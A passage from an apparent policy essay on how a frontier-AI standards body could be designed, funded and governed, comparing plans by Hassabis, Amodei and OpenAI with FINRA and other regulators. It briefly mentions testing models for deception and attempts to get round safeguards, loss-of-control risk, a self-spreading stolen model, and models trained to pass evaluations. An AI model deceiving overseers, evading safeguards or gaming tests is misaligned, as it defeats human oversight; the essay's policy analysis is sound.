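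The pace of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. In the eastern bluefin fishery, about 15 years passed between the first agreed cuts and limits that worked. The ITU set its deadlines three decades after Tonga's filings, and even an urgent grid standard for data centres has taken more than two years. Several generations of frontier models can appear in that time.

Preparation can make up for some of this. When the 2003 blackout came, the industry's draft law had existed for four years, and Congress still needed two more to pass it. Governments could write a common AI testing standard, and draft the laws to adopt it, before an accident creates support for them. But waiting for an accident to create that support relies on the damage being limited. Most customers had their power back within a few days of the blackout, and the bluefin recovered in about a decade. An engineered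 disease, or a stolen model that spreads from computer to computer, might not leave people the same chance to make rules afterwards.

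## Who would write the standard, run the tests and pay?

When Congress made the grid's reliability rules binding in 2005, it passed a text that the power industry had written. The AI industry has started to write its own rules. In June and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. All three include outside testing, but they differ on who should do it and whether a bad result should stop a release.

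### Three plans from the developers

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body that brokerage firms pay for and that regulates them under the supervision of the SEC, the US securities regulator. His plan would work like this:

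1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and sets a threshold on them. Any model that reaches it counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether or not users can download it. Weaker models are exempt.
2. The developer hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with anything that touches national security.
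4. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months, and drops those that models have outgrown. It consults developers at first, but later writes its own "held-out" tests, which developers never see.
5. Developers take part voluntarily to begin with. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.

Developers would provide most of the money, since the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests had proved reliable, and if nobody had that job, a voluntary scheme could stay voluntary for years. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise roadmap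 to compulsory rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for compulsory rules from the start, modelled on the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These evaluators could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, which is understandable after officials shut off his company's models in June without publishing their reasons.

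OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run the tests but "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, which would give developers that want government customers a reason to cooperate.

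| | Hassabis | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A standards body, with federal help on national security | A federal agency, or private evaluators it authorises | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies |
| Who pays | Mostly developers | Not specified | Congress pays for CAISI |
| Compulsory? | Later | Yes | Once CAISI has the capacity |
| After a bad result | Eventually, no release in the US | Government can block or reverse the release | The developer decides |

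Of the three, only Amodei's gives a public official a clear power to say no. But as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, an agency with strong powers may still depend on the company it regulates for its knowledge.

### The plan loses its government

The White House seemed ready to adopt something like Hassabis's idea. Kahn cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a proposal for a self-regulatory body under the SEC. Kahn explains this unlikely choice by saying that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. That is an overstatement, because FERC, the federal energy regulator, supervises the power grid's self-regulator in much the same way. Neither agency has experience testing AI models, so either would at first rely on the body it was meant to supervise.

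The proposal then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* summarises reporting that officials had drafted an executive order, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work on voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", and said these should complement compulsory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were working together.

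The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the details on 24 September. The companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight.

According to 李, the authority would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to run enough tests. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI,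 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out any enforcement powers.

The authority was apparently still a plan in early December 2026. The September reports describe an organisation with a provisional name, a list of possible leaders and no settled membership, and the companies had not publicly announced a launch. It is separate from the White House accord of 29 September, which is in force but creates no new body. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord's signatories, who include Meta, also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Industry may therefore end up writing the rules in two overlapping groups, with Meta belonging only to the accord.

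### How FINRA works

American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so a firm can't resign and go on serving customers. FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. FINRA inspects more than 3,000 firms and can fine a firm, suspend a broker, or expel either from the industry. Firms and brokers can appeal these penalties within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA. Member firms pay for the system, mainly through fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading. Governors from outside the industry outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board.

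A federal appeals court limited one of these powers in 2024. FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and the court ruled that it probably couldn't do so until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body isn't allowed to make the final decision itself. An AI regulator set up like FINRA might therefore need a government official's approval before it could force a dangerous model off the market, and the delay would matter most in an emergency.

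Under the September plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, no law would oblige a developer to join or stay, no agency would approve the rules, and a developer that the authority treated unfairly could not appeal to a public body.

### What FINRA's record shows

Kahn collects the main complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of serving the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that works for securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 from public records that deserved the label. SLCG's clients benefit when brokers look bad, so its count may be too high, but it is still hard to explain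 why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves credit for publishing records that few other professions make available, but it could have kept more of these people out of the industry.

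Supporters of the FINRA model mostly argue that the alternatives are worse. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the US standards agency, says the model suits complex fields where the law is immature, because industry can act faster than government while an agency oversees it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief AI official, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Kahn also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter, but approval from companies that the body would regulate is weak evidence that it would be strict.

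A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. Public agencies have failed in the same way. That year the SEC's inspector general found that the SEC, which had no industry funding to compromise it, had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff over 16 years and never exposed him. Staff who don't understand what they are looking at will miss a fraud whoever pays them, and this lack of expertise is probably a bigger worry for AI than industry funding.

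### Who pays, and who picks the tester

A developer-funded standards body has a conflict of interest. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares it to credit rating agencies. Those agencies charge the companies whose bonds they rate, and they gave high ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008.

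Cleaner evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The accounting scholars John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it switched to charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make audits more accurate. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random half of 473 plants, Esther Duflo and three other economists then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and measured some plants a second time to check. These auditors were 80%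 less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

The source of the money may matter less than whether the payer can choose the tester or stop paying. The European Medicines Agency gets around nine-tenths of its budget from industry fees, but EU law sets them and a company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. Frontier developers would have much more power over a body they funded than drug companies or brokers do. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has thousands of members and can lose any one of them without much trouble. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of a standards body's costs, the body would lose a third of its staff if one of them left.

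Voluntary evaluators already face a similar problem, since developers decide whether to invite them back. The developers' own rules are no substitute for outside evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

A government body avoids the fee problem but has trouble keeping people. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people for that reason is awkward in a field where most experts have worked for a developer. 李 lists Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, as a possible scientific adviser for the new authority. Vinh Nguyen,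 formerly the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, points out in the interview with Klonick that developers complain about a lack of competent outside auditors but have hired the competent ones themselves.

Short staffing matters more under OpenAI's plan, because every missed deadline would let a model through. Deadlines can be risky even without that rule, as in drug regulation. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that medicines the US drug regulator approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The regulator disputed their data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but hurried approvals are clearly a risk.

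### Dividing the job in three

Nguyen and colleagues propose to split a standards body's work into separate functions with separate funding.

| Function | In the hospital example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: what "safe" and "tested" mean | Deciding that more than 5 break-ins in 50 attempts is too many | Only neutral sources, with no money from AI companies |
| Infrastructure: shared testing equipment | Building the software that runs the attempts and logs them | Developers, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks |
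| Evaluation: running the tests | Making the 50 attempts and reporting the count | Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would do this; the article names no payer |

They would also have each developer sign a multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Kat Duffy, one of the three, says in the interview with Klonick that people who evaluate models shouldn't decide what counts as safe.

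The split deals with the worst conflict of interest, in which a developer pays for the rule that its own model must pass. It works less well if "infrastructure" includes the tests. If a developer's engineers built the sealed hospital network, they would know its weaknesses, and that knowledge might end up in the next model they trained. The developers' money should probably go to computers, logging software and secure rooms, while the evaluators write the tasks.

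The article is about an American body, and each part gets harder with several countries involved. Neutral funding for specifications would have to come from governments, which aren't neutral about one another. The World Health Organization lost its largest government funder when the United States withdrew in January 2026, and a standards body that relied on the United States for a quarter of its budget would run the same risk. Funding by many governments on a fixed scale would help, and specifications are the cheapest of the three functions because they mostly need a few experts.

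Shared infrastructure would be more exposed, because much of the necessary computing power is in the United States or belongs to American companies. An order like the export control directive of June 2026 could lock Japanese or French evaluators out of equipment their governments relied on. An international body would want copies of the testing software, and enough computers to run it, in at least two jurisdictions.

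The evaluators would be the easiest part to internationalise, since national institutes already exist and could take the role that the article gives to RAND. For secret findings, Nguyen and colleagues recommend three tiers of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. China and the United States would probably see only each other's public ratings, so they would have little to check.

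### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

Members have also used standards bodies against rivals, which has led to lawsuits. An officer of a boiler parts company helped write a letter from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that cast doubt on a competitor's safety device, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable. Six years later the Court allowed a claim against a steel conduit maker after steel companies brought 230 people to a standards meeting to vote down plastic conduit. The conduit case is relevant to makers of open models because 李 reports a worry in the industry that the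 new authority could become a barrier to entry for them, and its founders mostly sell closed models.

Sharing test methods is fairly safe legally, because it doesn't stop anyone from competing. Hassabis's plan goes much further, since the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. If three companies agreed in private to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies had agreed to limit supply. In June, OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat information, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents.

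Industry bodies usually answer antitrust objections by pointing to government supervision. In 1975 the US Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates because Congress had put the SEC in charge of reviewing them. The authority planned in September would have no supervising agency, so it couldn't make that argument and would be in a weaker legal position than the FINRA-style body the companies first wanted. Even an American exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, which enforces its own competition law. The safest arrangement is probably for the body to report evidence and for governments to order any pause.

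### Seats for countries that only buy models

Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an international authority. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start, and protecting funding for tests of privacy and other rights. Kahn thinks a strict American standard could become the world's default anyway, much as many countries' drug regulators rely on American approvals. Both may be right, since a country can follow a standard it resents to avoid losing access to a product.

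A standard limited to allied countries would leave out most of the world. Kenya and India aren't among the countries named, though people there will use the same models, often in languages that the AI judges in the joint tests handled badly.

The fund that helps poorer countries stop using ozone-destroying chemicals has a committee of seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones. If they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. An AI body could use a similar rule, with one group for countries that have frontier developers and another for those that don't. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding other countries to that group, such as those with large data centres or developers close to the frontier, would avoid this.

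Poorer members would need money for staff who can understand the test reports, because without them a vote would be of little use. They could also ask for a few paid positions for their evaluators at the larger institutes.

Someone also has to call the first meeting. Nguyen and colleagues argue that industry can't supply a neutral convener. Britain has volunteered, and WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the United States. Britain isn't fully neutral, because it worries about losing access to American models, but it has a respected institute and no purely British-owned company that rivals the American leaders.

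### Tests that go stale

A test loses value once developers know that a release depends on it. Tabassi says in the interview that developers will then train models to pass it, which is much cheaper than making them safe. If the threshold is public, a developer can run the test privately and submit the model only when it is sure to pass. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data. Tabassi adds that the public will take "passed" to mean "safe".

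Hassabis would keep the tests secret and change them often. To keep them secret, evaluators must run them where the developer can't record them, which is hard when the model runs on the developer's own computers. Frequent changes make results harder to compare. If a model scores 19 out of 50 on the January version of the hospital test and its successor scores 14 on the July version, the successor may be safer or the July test may be harder. School examination boards deal with this by repeating some questions from year to year. Evaluators could do the same by keeping 10 of the 50 tasks from the last version, as long as those 10 stayed secret.

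Quarterly updates would also be too fast for any existing international procedure. A test updated every quarter would go through 20 versions during one of the ISO/IEC committee's usual five-year revision cycles, and two during the objection period of the 1958 vehicle agreement. Governments would have to approve the parts that change more slowly, such as the list of dangers, the limits and the rules on access, and leave the test tasks to the evaluators.

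Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because models change quickly and a certificate for one model at one moment is soon out of date. Countries could also agree on this kind of certification sooner, but developers could more easily satisfy it on paper. Bennett complained that large firms under FINRA found it cheaper to break the rules than to follow them, so inspectors would still need to run their own surprise tests.
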